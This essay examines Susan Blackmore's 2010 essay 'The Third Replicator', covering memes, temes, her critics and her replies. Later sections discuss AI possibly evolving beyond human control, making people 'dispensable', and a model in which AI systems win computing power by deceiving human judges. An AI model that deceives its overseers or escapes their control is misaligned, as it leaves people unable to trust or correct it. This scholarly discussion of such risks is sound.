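# Susan Blackmore's essay "The Third Replicator" (New York Times, 2010)

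## What Blackmore published in August 2010 and the ideas it builds on

"The Third Replicator" is an essay by the British psychologist Susan Blackmore, which the New York Times published on 22 August 2010. Blackmore argues that genes evolve, human culture evolves in much the same way, and a third kind of evolution is now starting on Earth. In this third kind, she argues, machines copy, vary and select digital information, and people are the stepping stone to it. She also posted the essay on an academic forum under the title *Temes* (2010).

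Blackmore took a doctorate in parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy and clairvoyance, and came to think that such experiences are by-products of abnormal brain function. In 1995 chronic fatigue kept her in bed for a year. She spent part of that time rereading *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, according to *Memes and Tremes*, Nguyen-Robertson's report of a talk Blackmore gave in 2018. Her book *The Meme Machine* (1999) grew out of that rereading and made her one of the main advocates of memetics, the study of culture as the evolution of memes. The 2010 essay takes nearly all its vocabulary from Dawkins.

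### Replicators, vehicles and memes

Dawkins (1976) conjectured in *Memes*, the last chapter of the book's first edition, that "all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities", wherever it is found and whatever its chemistry. A replicator is information that gets copied, with variation, in competition with other versions. Genes are the familiar example, but the definition doesn't require DNA, so a tune can also be a replicator. Dawkins wrote that the copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him, and the one in his songbook would probably not last much longer, but he expected copies of the tune to be around for centuries. The replicator is the pattern, which can outlast any single copy. Blackmore uses the word "replicator" but finds it misleading because it suggests the thing that does the copying, and she thinks "replicatee" might have been better.

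Dawkins named longevity, fecundity (how many copies there are) and copying-fidelity (how accurate they are) as the qualities that make some replicators more successful than others. Blackmore uses this list whenever she explains why one copying technology displaces another. For instance, digital music files overtake records and tapes because they yield more copies and more accurate ones.

A vehicle carries and protects the replicator that built it, but is not itself copied. A cat is a vehicle for cat genes. If it loses an ear in a fight, its kittens will still have two, because they develop from its genes and not from its injured body. Some biologists and philosophers prefer "interactor", and Blackmore uses both terms.

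On this view, evolution takes three steps: copying, variation and selection. A story going round an office can show all three. People copy the story when they retell it. They also vary it, because, as Blackmore points out in *The Power of Memes*, people embellish stories and forget words. Listeners then select among the versions by repeating the ones they enjoyed and dropping the others. After enough rounds the story may be much funnier, though nobody planned the final version. Blackmore stresses the word "must": given the three steps, she holds, design has to appear, with no designer and no foresight. This requires the survivors to pass on to the next copies whatever helped them survive, because without that inheritance selection only sorts what is already there.

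Dawkins coined "meme" as a name for a replicator in culture. He wanted a noun for a unit of cultural transmission, or of imitation, and shortened the Greek-derived "mimeme" so that it sounded like "gene". According to Blackmore's *Evolution and Memes*, he mainly wanted to stop readers from thinking that the gene was the only thing evolution could work on. Blackmore took the idea much further. She uses "meme" for whatever people copy when they imitate one another, including songs, skills, scientific theories and bogus medical treatments. Zuckerman (2008), in *ted2008 memes and temes*, reports another example from her talk at the TED conference, the fold that hotels put in the toilet paper. Blackmore had found it in almost every hotel and even in a jungle camp in Assam. The people who fold the paper picked up the habit from others.

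Memes obviously exist on so wide a definition, as Blackmore says, but she leaves open whether it helps to think of culture as a population of replicators. Writers on memetics have also argued for decades about whether memes have vehicles. In Blackmore's example, Frederick makes a mess of a fig pudding but gives Frances the written recipe. Frances need not repeat his mistakes, and the recipe relates to the pudding roughly as genes relate to a body. If Frances instead learns by watching Frederick cook, she copies his mistakes too, and the distinction between instructions and product disappears. Blackmore answers that copying the instructions works better than copying the product, and that memes, being young, have only partly made this change. Factory goods are already copied from instructions. When a car sells well, the maker runs the production line again instead of copying cars off the street.

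### How a third replicator came in

Under this broad definition, memes include anything that passes between people, or between people and artefacts such as books and computers, so a website is a meme just as a spoken word is. For years Blackmore wondered whether high-tech products deserved a separate name, but she found no principled way to draw the line. She thought a false distinction would be worse than none, so she called everything a meme.

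An invitation to write about culture on other planets changed her mind. Blackmore (2010), in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose*, a chapter for the NASA volume *Cosmos and Culture*, describes being forced to think the matter through again and concluding that there is an important transition after all. She sent the chapter to the editors in December 2007. (The book took a while to come out. NASA's catalogue dates *Dangerous Memes* to 2009, Blackmore's own list to 2010.)

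She reasons that replicators evolve together with whatever copies them. Genes built animals as vehicles, and one of those animals, the human being, became able to imitate and so became the copying machinery for memes. The same thing might happen again with memes, which have led people to build presses, recorders and computers. These machines store and carry memes as vehicles do, and some now do copying of their own. Comparing websites with songs had not helped Blackmore draw a distinction, so she based it on the machinery that copies them. She named the information copied by machines "temes", for technological memes.

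The cosmic setting mattered as well. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake had proposed an equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy able to communicate with us. Blackmore offered a replacement that leaves intelligence out:

$$N = n \times f_{R1} \times f_{R2} \times f_{R3} \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of such civilisations and $n$ is the number of planets in the galaxy. $f_{R1}$ is the fraction of those planets on which a first replicator survives, $f_{R2}$ is the fraction of those on which a second also survives, and $f_{R3}$ is the same for a third. $L$ is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator persists. She put in no numbers and said that far too little is known to do so. But the equation shows why she needed a third replicator. A planet of animals that only sing to one another and copy one another's tools sends no signals into space. To send signals,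 she thought, a species needs machinery outside its own bodies that stores and transmits information.

Blackmore is more hesitant in this chapter than in her later writing. She traces the history of copying technology and notes how much of the work was left to people. Writing made memes last longer, but they had to be copied by hand. Printing mechanized the copying, but people still chose what to print. She saw the important change in search engines, which were starting to take over selection, and in programs that assemble essays from old ones. She wrote that "perhaps" these were true teme machines, which carry out all three steps without people. But she added that the steps were not yet bound together as they are in a living organism, which carries its own copying machinery inside it.

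Blackmore's definition of a teme also became stricter over the next three years. The 2007 chapter defines temes as information copied by technology other than human brains, so copying alone seems to be enough. *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, written after the TED talk, counts the information copied by books and phones as the beginning of the third replicator. It says there were already "plenty of temes", although true teme machines were still to come. In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, an answer to the website Edge's annual question, Blackmore (2009) held that a new replicator has truly arrived once machines do all the copying, varying and selecting. The forum version of the August 2010 essay excludes books, which it groups with cars as "passive lumps of metal, paper and ink", and defines temes as digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. This much stricter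 definition is better than the 2007 one, under which a photocopier would have started a new form of evolution.

### From New Scientist to the New York Times

Blackmore presented the idea at TED in February 2008. Her talk closely followed the NASA chapter, including its opening image of cultural evolution as a dangerous child let loose on the world. Zuckerman's report, posted from the conference on 28 February, is a good guide to what she said, because a commenter who signed as "S.", and whom Zuckerman addressed as Sue, thanked him for explaining it so clearly.

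Blackmore next wrote a magazine version. *Tremes*, a dated list of her work on the subject, records a first draft in May 2009, an appeal on 29 July for New Scientist readers to suggest a name, and the article, "Evolution's third replicator: Genes, memes, and now what?", on 1 August.

A year later the essay appeared in The Stone, a Times series of short pieces by contemporary philosophers, moderated by the philosopher Simon Critchley. When the series launched, Philosophy News' *philosophy goes mainstream* asked whether it would be good for philosophy or just trivialise it. The Stone had an arrangement with On the Human, a forum for humanists and scientists at the National Humanities Center in North Carolina. NC State's *Comstock Editor of Humanities Site* describes the forum as publishing two essays a month under the philosopher Gary Comstock. Blackmore's piece went up there almost at once,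 at 05:25 universal time on 23 August according to the National Humanities Center's *current controversies* feed.

Blackmore answered the separate discussions on both sites. On the forum she replied to commenters one by one and then posted a general response, which the National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2010) feed dates to 1 September. Her reply to the newspaper's readers, "Copy That", followed on 3 September, according to her own list. She had invited argument in the forum version, where she warns that some readers may find her assertions outrageous and explains that she is deliberately putting the case in its strongest form.

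*Susan Blackmore's Publications on Memes*, her bibliography, lists the Times essay as the 2009 New Scientist article "republished", which is fair enough for the central idea. *Susan Blackmore's "temes"* (2010), a commentary that appeared on On Memetics three days after the essay, also treated it as the latest instalment of a series that included the TED talk and the magazine article.

"Republished" is too strong, because the forum version contains material that cannot have appeared in a magazine article of August 2009. It cites three chapters from 2010, two by Blackmore and one by the philosopher William Wimsatt, and discusses a reply to a post on The Stone, a series the Times started only that year. Blackmore called the Times text "the same piece" as the forum's, so the newspaper's version was presumably also largely new, though an editor may well have cut the references.

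Blackmore opens the essay with a puzzle about why information can apparently increase when matter and energy cannot, and her explanation is copying. The same idea appears in similar terms early in the NASA chapter, just after the introduction. She does not open with the dangerous child from the chapter and the talk, or with techno-memes "gearing up to take control", as in the 2009 Edge answer. The opening, too, suggests that she rebuilt the argument for each version from existing material, which is probably what she meant by "republished".

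### From teme to treme

Blackmore used "teme", short for "technological meme", to mean information that some technology copies outside human brains, but she never much liked the word. It sounded like "team", and Wired magazine spelt it that way within days of her TED talk. She considered "artemes", for artificial memes, but objected that they are no more artificial than people. Readers sent in dozens of suggestions. The philosopher of biology John Wilkins proposed "simulemes" in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009).

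Blackmore's 2009 Edge answer already gives "treme", short for "tertiary memes", as an alternative to "teme". She tried it a couple of times, found that it caused confusion, and in 2013 announced with some regret that she would keep "temes". The next year, fed up with people who could not spell "temes", she switched to "tremes" as what she called a little memetic experiment, to see which word would do better. She has mostly used "tremes" since. Her later web page even describes her as using "tremes" in her 2008 TED talk, but Zuckerman's report and her own note from that week both have "temes".

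## The argument from evolutionary theory and its warning about people

Blackmore first claims that human ancestors released memes when they began to imitate one another, and then that one replicator can build on the vehicles of another. She uses these two claims to argue that a new replicator has emerged before and could therefore emerge again. Her third claim is that a third replicator is now emerging, because computers are starting to copy, vary and select information themselves.

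### From imitation to computers

Songbirds copy sounds, some great apes copy actions, and whales and dolphins imitate too, but Blackmore argues that only people copy almost anything, and that this general ability started a new kind of evolution. She doesn't claim to know why the ability arose, though she mentions the suggestion that a changing climate favoured copying skills from others over learning them afresh. Ways of lighting fires and making stone tools then competed for the use of human brains. She argues that this competition helped spread genes for brains that were better at copying, even though big brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous in an upright species with a narrow pelvis.

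Most theorists of cultural evolution think that people evolved culture because it helped their genes, and that genes keep culture "on a leash", in the biologist Edward O. Wilson's phrase. Blackmore thinks there is no leash, and compares memes to a parasite that gradually adapted to its host. The disagreement matters to the rest of her argument because, if culture is only a product of genes, there was no second replicator and she has no earlier case to generalise from.

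The second claim rests on that case, in which a vehicle for genes, the human body, became copying machinery for memes. For the pattern to repeat, memes must have vehicles, and one of those vehicles must become copying machinery in turn. But Blackmore also holds that memes had no stable vehicles until very recently. People pass on songs and ways of building houses by voice, by gesture or on paper, and nothing in the process clearly corresponds to a body. So she has to show that memes have since acquired vehicles. Her examples are the car factory and the printing press.

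A car factory makes thousands of near-identical cars from a template, not by copying other cars. The cars compete for buyers, and if a model is popular the factory makes more from the same template. Books are printed in the same way. The template corresponds to the genes and the car to the body. Copying the instructions works better than copying the product because damage to one product isn't passed on. A dent in one car doesn't appear in the next car off the line, but a mechanic who built a car by copying the dented one might well reproduce the dent, and the next mechanic would add new mistakes. Blackmore suggests that replicators start by copying the product and move towards copying the instructions, as life seems to have done in going from RNA to DNA.

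Blackmore's third claim is that computers have begun to copy, vary and select. They are meme vehicles, like cars and books, but cars and books can't copy anything. As she put it on the forum, "The vehicle of one replicator becomes the replication machinery for the next." In 2010, she wrote, people still did most of the varying and selecting, guided by evolved desires for things like amusement, sex and food. She thought search engines were the clearest sign of change.

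The parallel between apes and computers is weaker than Blackmore makes it sound. The ape that began to imitate could already find food, heal its own wounds and have offspring that could imitate too. Computers can't do the equivalent; people mine the metals, run the chip plants and replace the broken servers. Unlike memes, a third replicator would therefore start out with copying machinery that couldn't maintain or reproduce itself. Blackmore saw this dependence as temporary. In the NASA chapter, she thought it might not be long before there were self-repairing computers and self-maintaining power stations.

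### Selection without a designer

Blackmore's argument needs selection to produce results that nobody intends. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that one in every hundred copies of a text on a network contains a small change, and that in each round of copying the changed version leaves 10% more copies than the original. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the standard formula for the next round:

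$$x' = \frac{x f}{\bar{f}}$$

Here $x$ is the variant's share of all copies, $f$ is its fitness (how many copies each copy leaves) and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness of the population. If $x = 0.01$, $f = 1.1$ and the original has a fitness of 1, the average is 1.001. The variant's share then rises from 1% to about 1.1%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

But the ratio of changed to unchanged copies grows by a factor of 1.1 in every round. It starts at 1 to 99, so the two versions are level when

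$$1.1^{n} = 99, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.2$$

The variant reaches half of all copies in about 48 rounds and 99% after another 48 or so. Reaching half takes about seven weeks at one round a day, or less than a minute at one round a second. Nobody has to compare the versions or know that one of them is spreading. The result is the same whether the 10% advantage comes from people preferring the changed text or from a program ranking it higher.

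Even so, Blackmore's claim that design "must" appear is a little too strong. If one in ten of the variant's copies loses the change, each copy leaves only 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 changed copies, and the variant dwindles despite its advantage. Harris shows more generally that average fitness is sure to rise only when mutation rates are very low. Digital copying easily meets this condition, but its errors then supply almost no variation, so variation has to come from something else. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses reproduce without varying at all.

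### What Blackmore warns of

Blackmore thinks the third replicator might make as much difference as imitation did. People spread over the planet, used up its resources and altered its ecosystems, and she expects teme machines to do the same, "only faster". She observes that people willingly provide ever more energy to power the Internet. She suggests that the ecological troubles of the time might be an inevitable result of Earth gaining a third replicator, rather than mainly people's fault.

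Blackmore makes a fairly limited claim about people. Machines still depend on them, "not least to run the power stations", but as temes multiply and use more energy and resources, the human role "becomes ever less significant". The forum version calls people "stepping stones from one replicator to the next", not servants, and doesn't predict that machines will attack or exterminate anyone. When a commenter accused her of childish fear, she answered that she was talking about "vast and powerful distributed processes", not machines running amok. She leaves readers to decide whether the story is tragic or beautiful.

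Blackmore had been less guarded in her TED talk, where she said that temes "use us to suck up more resources". In *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008), a post on the blog Neuroanthropology, an anthropologist objected that she was giving an abstraction a personality with drives and desires. Her answer is in the NASA chapter, where she says that replicators have no plans or desires, and that "selfish" means only that they multiply whenever conditions allow, regardless of the effect on anything else. This answer is good enough, because her warning about energy doesn't depend on replicators wanting anything. If machines make more copies of something, those copies take up more storage and power.

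In her replies on the forum, she also compared people to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that other cells absorbed long ago. She wrote that people "may end up as little more than the energy providers" in a larger system. She came back to the idea at a conference in Cologne. Blackmore (2014), in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, imagines people scurrying about and building ever bigger machines while the intellectual action goes on beyond their understanding. The comparison is bleak about human independence but not about human survival, since mitochondria still exist and the cells that rely on them for power can't easily do without them.

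Blackmore's 2009 answer to Edge was much harsher. She imagined machines that replicate themselves, perhaps through nanotechnology or because large computer systems acquire their own power supplies and the ability to repair themselves. "Then we would become dispensable," she wrote, and whether people lived or died would make no difference to the machines' further evolution. This conflicts with the mitochondria comparison, in which the larger system still depends on people. The August 2010 essay falls between these two positions. It mentions digital worlds that grow independently of humans, but it keeps people at the power stations and doesn't repeat the word "dispensable".

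### Whether harm follows

The whole argument generalises from one earlier transition, from genes to memes. Blackmore admits in the NASA chapter that a single planet gives her little evidence. One case can show that a vehicle can become copying machinery, but not how often this happens or what usually happens to the species that made it possible.

Blackmore's one precedent, the meme, turned out well for its human hosts. On her account, memes began as something like a parasite and might have killed off our ancestors, but genes and memes adapted to each other and the relationship became symbiotic. So a replicator can have its own evolution without destroying what it depends on. The NASA chapter's table of possible outcomes for a third replicator includes the end of all life on the planet and the survival of the machines alone, but also all three replicators evolving together and people merging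 with machines. She thought it impossible to judge how stable coexistence would be.

Blackmore offers one clue about what makes a parasite dangerous. Germs that pass from parent to child tend to be milder than germs that pass between unrelated hosts, presumably because the first kind needs its host to live long enough to have children. She suggests that memes probably spread mostly within families at first and now spread more between peers. Machines copy information to one another with no family line, so by this rule temes should be dangerous parasites. But Boudry notes in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off a host population and that viruses often become less lethal over time.

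Lo and Zhao (2026) model a similar relationship mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an AI system can either use some of its resources to help people or use them all to replicate itself. Helping people in general gives it no advantage over rival systems, because they also benefit from a thriving human population. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them, for example by restoring those first after a breakdown, and only while the systems can't restore themselves.

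The machines' dependence on people also gives people some protection against extinction in this model. If machines can't recover from breakdowns alone, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and their harmful influence fades before the number of people reaches zero. People lose this protection when machines can grow without human help. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it agrees with Blackmore's 2009 view that the danger comes when machines can maintain and reproduce themselves. It also suggests that the size of people's role, which the essay describes as shrinking, matters less for their survival than whether machines could take that role over.

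### Who selects and who controls

In 2010 the Internet was growing because people bought computers and subscriptions and looked at advertisements, which led companies to build more servers. By Blackmore's strict definition, information that people select is a meme. She guessed in the forum discussion that the amount of information machines copied, varied and selected was "tiny but growing". If so, temes can't have caused much of the ecological trouble of 2010, which conflicts with her suggestion that it came from the arrival of a third replicator. Her warning about resources may still be right as a forecast.

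Some writers would say the distinction between human and natural selection doesn't matter here. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009) treats deliberate breeding as a special case of natural selection in which the breeder is part of the environment. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people who are nominally in control often have to do what competition requires, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection by buyers and engineers is closer to domestication. Just as a breeder can choose docile animals, a market, however ruthless, can reward docile machines. But they see a grave danger if superintelligent machines ever reproduce and compete without human supervision.

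Both sides can be right about evolution in general, but Blackmore can't use the broader definition because her distinction between memes and temes depends on who does the selecting. When people pay for one service and drop another, they are doing the selecting. In her Cologne talk, she argued that people would probably be unable to resist the machines' demand for resources without giving up communication technologies they love. This is plausible even without a third replicator, because people's separate choices can add up to a result that nobody controls, as drivers' choices do in a traffic jam.

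A forum commenter called Jim was more hopeful. He expected people to gain direct control over evolution as they merged with their technology, and he hoped the individual person would become evolution's conscious goal. Blackmore answered, "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside." She said people affect biological evolution through cloning and genetic engineering but can never control it. This is too sweeping, because dog breeders work inside biological evolution and still get roughly the dogs they want. According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock now account for more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, so insiders can also change the process enormously. But nobody set out to reach that figure, and Blackmore has a good case if she means only that no one controls the whole process.

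William Benzon, who had written about cultural evolution for the same forum, doubted that machines were autonomous enough to have temes. As a thought experiment, he imagined a self-replicating factory on the Moon, which he said would surely be full of them. A 1980 summer study, published in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), had proposed such a factory. A 100-ton "seed" factory would use lunar materials to build copies of itself, and the copies could build more. But people on Earth could reprogram it and improve or enlarge later versions "by remote design and control". Because people would still control the design while the machines did the copying, the factory wouldn't clearly contain temes on Blackmore's definition.

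Blackmore called it a nice example but pointed out that it assumed people would stay in overall control. "I doubt this will now be possible," she added, without giving a reason there. By 2015 she had stopped hedging and, according to her own list, titled a blog post "AI is already evolving beyond our control".

Later writers have given better reasons. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry grants the risk but observes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Harris makes the problem more precise with a model in which AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones get computing power. If deceiving the human judges gets a system more computing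 power, selection favours deception as well as real ability. People could then keep control of the resources and still get machines they didn't want. This supports Blackmore's view that people can affect the process without controlling it. But people still select the systems in Harris's model, so the result would not be a third replicator by Blackmore's definition.

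## Objections from readers and critics, and Blackmore's replies

### Whether culture has replicators

Blackmore's argument from precedent fails if memes aren't replicators, and some leading researchers in cultural evolution had rejected memes before she proposed temes. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who model how genes and culture evolve together, wrote in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005) that "cultural variants are not replicators". In their view, people do much more than copy what they see. They prefer to imitate some people over others, they make mistakes, and their minds bias what they learn towards certain forms.

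The anthropologist Dan Sperber illustrated that pull with two drawings. If each person in a chain copies the previous person's version of a random scribble, errors accumulate. If the drawing is a rough five-pointed star, they don't, because everyone recognises a star and draws the one they already know. Sperber concluded that people mostly produce culture afresh instead of copying it, but Dawkins thought the star showed that copying becomes more accurate once people know the shape. Henrich and Boyd (2002) summarise other critics as arguing that if people transform ideas whenever they pass them on, those changes may shape culture much more than selection does.

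In *Précis of Evolution in Four Dimensions* (2007), the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb attack the version of memetics in which memes are circuits in the brain. Such circuits form through learning, so they are developed traits, like a trained muscle. People who improve a skill and then teach it pass on an acquired trait. Jablonka and Lamb therefore call the distinction between cultural replicators and their products "simply untenable". They add that people usually imitate with some understanding of the purpose, whereas DNA is copied regardless of what it does.

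In August 2009, Wilkins responded to the New Scientist article in a post on Evolving Thoughts. A former meme enthusiast who had published papers on the subject, he now objected that culture has no code, and nothing like the position on a chromosome where alternative genes compete. If people copy the habit of wearing a baseball cap backwards, he asked, does "backwards" mean exactly 180 degrees? He also thought memeticists had misunderstood genes, because DNA can't do anything without a cell. He had watched someone extract pure DNA, and it just sat in the test tube. Wilkins preferred the term "reproducers", meaning things that resemble their parents because their parents caused them. He argued that culture has plenty of these and that they are enough for it to evolve.

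Blackmore answered most of these points very briefly in the 2010 essay. Critics had objected that memes are not discrete and don't form lineages. She replied that some are indeed not discrete, but that some do form lineages. On fidelity, she referred readers to her other work. She gives fuller answers in *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution* (Blackmore 2010). People copy printed text very accurately and dance steps much less so, but she counts both as memes. She borrows an answer about units from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A whole gallery is too much for selection to work on and a blob of pink paint is too little, but people do buy posters of a single Monet.

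She also points out that perfect copying would leave no variation, so the useful question is how accurate copying has to be. The variant with a 10% advantage that dwindled when one copy in ten lost the change suggests a general rule. If a rare variant leaves $f$ copies for each copy its rivals leave, and a fraction $u$ of them lose the change, it spreads only if

$$f(1-u) > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad u < 1 - \frac{1}{f}$$

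A variant that is copied 10% more often than its rivals can survive errors in up to about 9% of its copies. A joke that people retell twice as often as its rivals survives even if they botch nearly half the retellings. So evolution by selection can still happen when copying is sloppy, but small advantages get lost.

Blackmore then argues that human imitation clearly supports cumulative evolution, so memes must be replicators. This doesn't answer Wilkins, who agrees that culture evolves but denies that it needs replicators to do so. Much of their disagreement is about the word "replicator". Blackmore applies it to anything that goes through the three steps, while Wilkins reserves it for things with a digital structure that are copied accurately. Henrich and Boyd raise a more substantive question, whether cultural evolution depends mainly on selection or on reconstruction, and Blackmore's short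 answers don't settle it.

Blackmore gives a better reply in *Gene and Meme* (2024), where she adopts a distinction of Boudry's. When a message merely triggers something the receiver already had, as with the star, nothing has replicated. But when the receiver uses what she knows to recover something new from the message, Boudry counts that as replication, however indirect the process. A cook needs to know about ovens to follow a recipe, for example, but she learns the quantities from it.

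All of this is a bigger problem for memes than for temes, because a server can copy a file without understanding it, and the copy is normally identical. Blackmore made this contrast in a commentary published with Jablonka and Lamb's *Précis*, using gossip as her example. When gossip spreads on the Internet rather than by word of mouth, she wrote, the copying is almost perfect and only the selection still depends on meaning. If she lost the argument about memes, she would lose her precedent for temes, but machines might still evolve information of their own. Even then, Wilkins would have seen a "third replicator" as one more among millions, because he regarded every new species as a new way for physical things to evolve.

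### Whether temes are just more memes

Other critics of the 2010 essay were willing to talk about memes but saw no need for temes. Hans-Cees Speel, who had written about memetics since the 1990s, compared computers with institutions such as governments, laws and religions, which are also too big for anyone to understand fully and also produce results that nobody foresaw or wanted. He asked why digital technology should be any different.

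Blackmore replied that a new evolutionary process needs a new means of copying, with variation and selection, not just a new kind of information. People still copy and choose an institution's rules and habits, so these remain memes no matter how much people lose control of the institution. This answers Speel well, because Blackmore never used loss of control as her test for a new replicator.

Ilya Nosyrev asked why stone tools, cars and books shouldn't be temes too. He wrote that stone axes changed so gradually that archaeologists from another planet might take them for fossils. He suggested that an axe-maker learned only two or three basic techniques from other people, then worked by repeatedly looking at a finished axe and striking off a flake. On this account, the form passed from axe to axe, with a person as the copying machine. Blackmore agreed that axes, cars and books have much the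 same status, and said the same of most computer programs. In her view, the change comes when such a product starts to copy, vary and select for itself, which axes have never done.

Andrew Atkinson said that transistor radios and iPhones pass from one generation to the next through culture, and asked whether temes are therefore simply the phenotypes of memes, the products that memes build. Blackmore accepted that a computer might be a phenotype of the instructions for building it. But she replied that temes are the information computers process, not the computers themselves, so his examples are not temes.

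Tim Tyler, who supports memetics, raises an objection that is harder to answer. In *Memetics still misunderstood* (2010), he argues that a person can copy an idea, machines can copy it next, and it can then return to people. He says it would be awkward if the idea switched between meme and teme depending on who was copying it. He prefers to call every unit of culture a meme, whatever copies it. He does not think bringing in intelligent machines would help, since people and machines would still share a great deal of material.

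Tyler wrote this before Blackmore posted her definitions on 1 September 2010. She was responding to a request from the roboticist Alan Winfield, and admitted that she didn't think she had ever defined "teme" formally. She offered two versions:

- "information copied, varied and selected by machine";
- "the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information".

She added that people don't count as machines here. Without the word "digital," the definition could cover the robots in Winfield's laboratory that imitate one another's movements.

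These definitions resolve the easier part of Tyler's objection. If someone emails a joke to a friend, several machines copy it on the way but don't vary or select it, so it stays a meme. The problem returns when machines copy, vary and select something for only part of the time it circulates. For example, a program might generate thousands of slogans, test them on other programs and keep the winners. An office worker might then repeat one with a word changed, and a colleague might put the new version on a website, where the program collects it and starts again. By either definition, the slogan is a teme for some of that time and a meme for the rest.

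Biologists don't say that a flu virus becomes a new kind of replicator when it passes from ducks to people, and Tyler could reasonably ask why slogans should be different. Blackmore's best answer would be that she is naming a process. A separate name is useful when a lineage goes through many rounds of copying inside machines, because the machines' way of selecting will shape it, but the name is of little use if the lineage keeps returning to people. So the definitions answer Tyler only for lineages that stay among machines. Naomi Most defended Blackmore in a comment dated 2 September in the National Humanities Center feed. She thought the whole idea was that temes evolve with no human brains involved, but she couldn't say where their variation would come from, since a program with errors usually won't run.

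Blackmore's 2024 definition adds the condition that the process should be independent of human control. This doesn't help with Tyler's problem, and it makes her reply to Speel harder to use because control is now part of the test.

### How much there was to name

Winfield (2010), whose research project had already debated temes at one of its meetings, had asked for a definition because he doubted that there was yet anything for the word to describe. On the forum he observed that culture existed long before Dawkins thought of memes, so Dawkins was naming the units of something everyone could see. In Winfield's view, technology had produced nothing with comparable "power, autonomy and singularity", so it was too early to argue about its units.

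Winfield looked for a possible example of a teme, Blackmore's proposed third replicator. He considered most of what was on the Internet, such as newspapers, gossip and photographs, to be ordinary human culture in digital form, and a cool idea that spread on Facebook was still a meme. He found the indexes that search engines build more promising, because computers make them for other computers to use. But Google, Facebook and Wikipedia would each have a different kind, and he wondered whether it made sense to speak of many separate "soups" of temes, alien to one another and to people.

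Blackmore agreed with most of this. She wrote that nearly everything on the Internet had been put there by people for other people, and that memes nearly always succeeded because somebody liked them or found them useful. She guessed that the truly machine-selected share was tiny but growing. She didn't know how much storage or processing it took up, and asked to hear from any expert who did.

That is a large concession, because she had announced the emergence of a third replicator in the essay and here had no measurement of its size or growth. Still, Winfield asks too much if he wants something as powerful as culture before anyone may name its units. Blackmore needed one clear case, however small. The first imitating apes presumably had very little culture, and she would say that memes had already begun.

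Her candidates were search engines, automatically generated spam sites, some anti-spam systems, free-roaming bots, and worms and viruses that their creators had abandoned. She didn't show that any of them went through all three steps. Nosyrev's additional example was irrelevant web pages that reach the top of the search results because their structure suits the engine. A machine's criterion selects these pages, but he admitted that, like computer viruses, they are rather passive and rely on software that people made.

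The neurologist Steven Novella had raised a similar doubt about the New Scientist article a year earlier. In that article, Blackmore had pointed out that search results go to other programs as well as to screens, so machines pass information to each other with no brain in between. Novella replied in *Memes and the Singularity* (2009) that the cycle isn't really complete without people, who give the information its context and use. He thought she was on to something, but that the transition would be hard to recognize while it was happening. Blackmore could disagree about the need for people to use the information, since her test doesn't require it to be useful to them. But she concedes in her description of search engines that the results depend on countless earlier searches and links, and in 2010 people were making many of those choices.

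Benzon argued on the forum that people should come to understand temes quickly, because they built digital technology and understand it better than they understand biology or culture. Blackmore expected the reverse, because temes are information that machines handle and people may never see. If she was right, temes would be very hard to observe, which made it all the more important to say what would count as evidence for them.

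### Analogy and prediction

Tyler quotes three hostile comments from the Times discussion. He chose them to show how people misunderstand memetics, so they don't show what the paper's readers thought in general, but their objections are reasonable. One commenter wrote of comparisons between evolution and the Internet, "These analogies neither explain nor predict anything." Another thought the meme idea merely described familiar facts in metaphors, without explaining how copying works or what counts as a mistake. The third argued that the constraints and starting conditions of culture are too unlike those of biology for the theory to carry over. A 2008 Neuroanthropology post responding to the TED talk had quoted a similar complaint from the blog Mind Hacks, that it was hard to see what predictions followed from memetics.

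In the 2010 chapter, Blackmore replies that Dawkins meant memes as a second replicator, not as an analogy, so differences between genes and memes are no surprise. Her reply doesn't show that the theory explains anything, but it is a reasonable answer to the comment about constraints, since such differences matter only if they prevent copying, variation or selection.

Blackmore acknowledges that memetics might turn out to be a waste of time even if memes exist. She imagines calling every city street with plane trees in it a "pleme". Plemes would certainly exist, and a researcher could count the cats and the deaths in them, but the science of plemetics would probably be a complete waste of time.

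The biologist David Sloan Wilson had put the problem more sharply, writing that if the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony are a powerful meme only because they are common, "we have achieved no insight." Solving it requires measuring a tune's ability to spread separately from how far it has spread, which Blackmore and two colleagues tried to do. They gave children aged four to eight a set of four keys that played the Beethoven and the openings of three other famous symphonies, and let them press whichever they liked until they got bored. They predicted that the children would play the Beethoven most, even if it wasn't their favourite. But they couldn't find children who were old enough for the task and hadn't already heard the music (one five-year-old said he knew all the tunes from *Peter and the Wolf*), so the experiment failed.

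Blackmore also claims success for the prediction that the parts of the human brain that grew most should be those involved in imitation, and she cites scanning studies that she says confirm it. This is weak support for memetics in particular, because Richerson and Boyd also think imitation was central to human evolution and could have predicted much the same without assuming that culture contains replicators.

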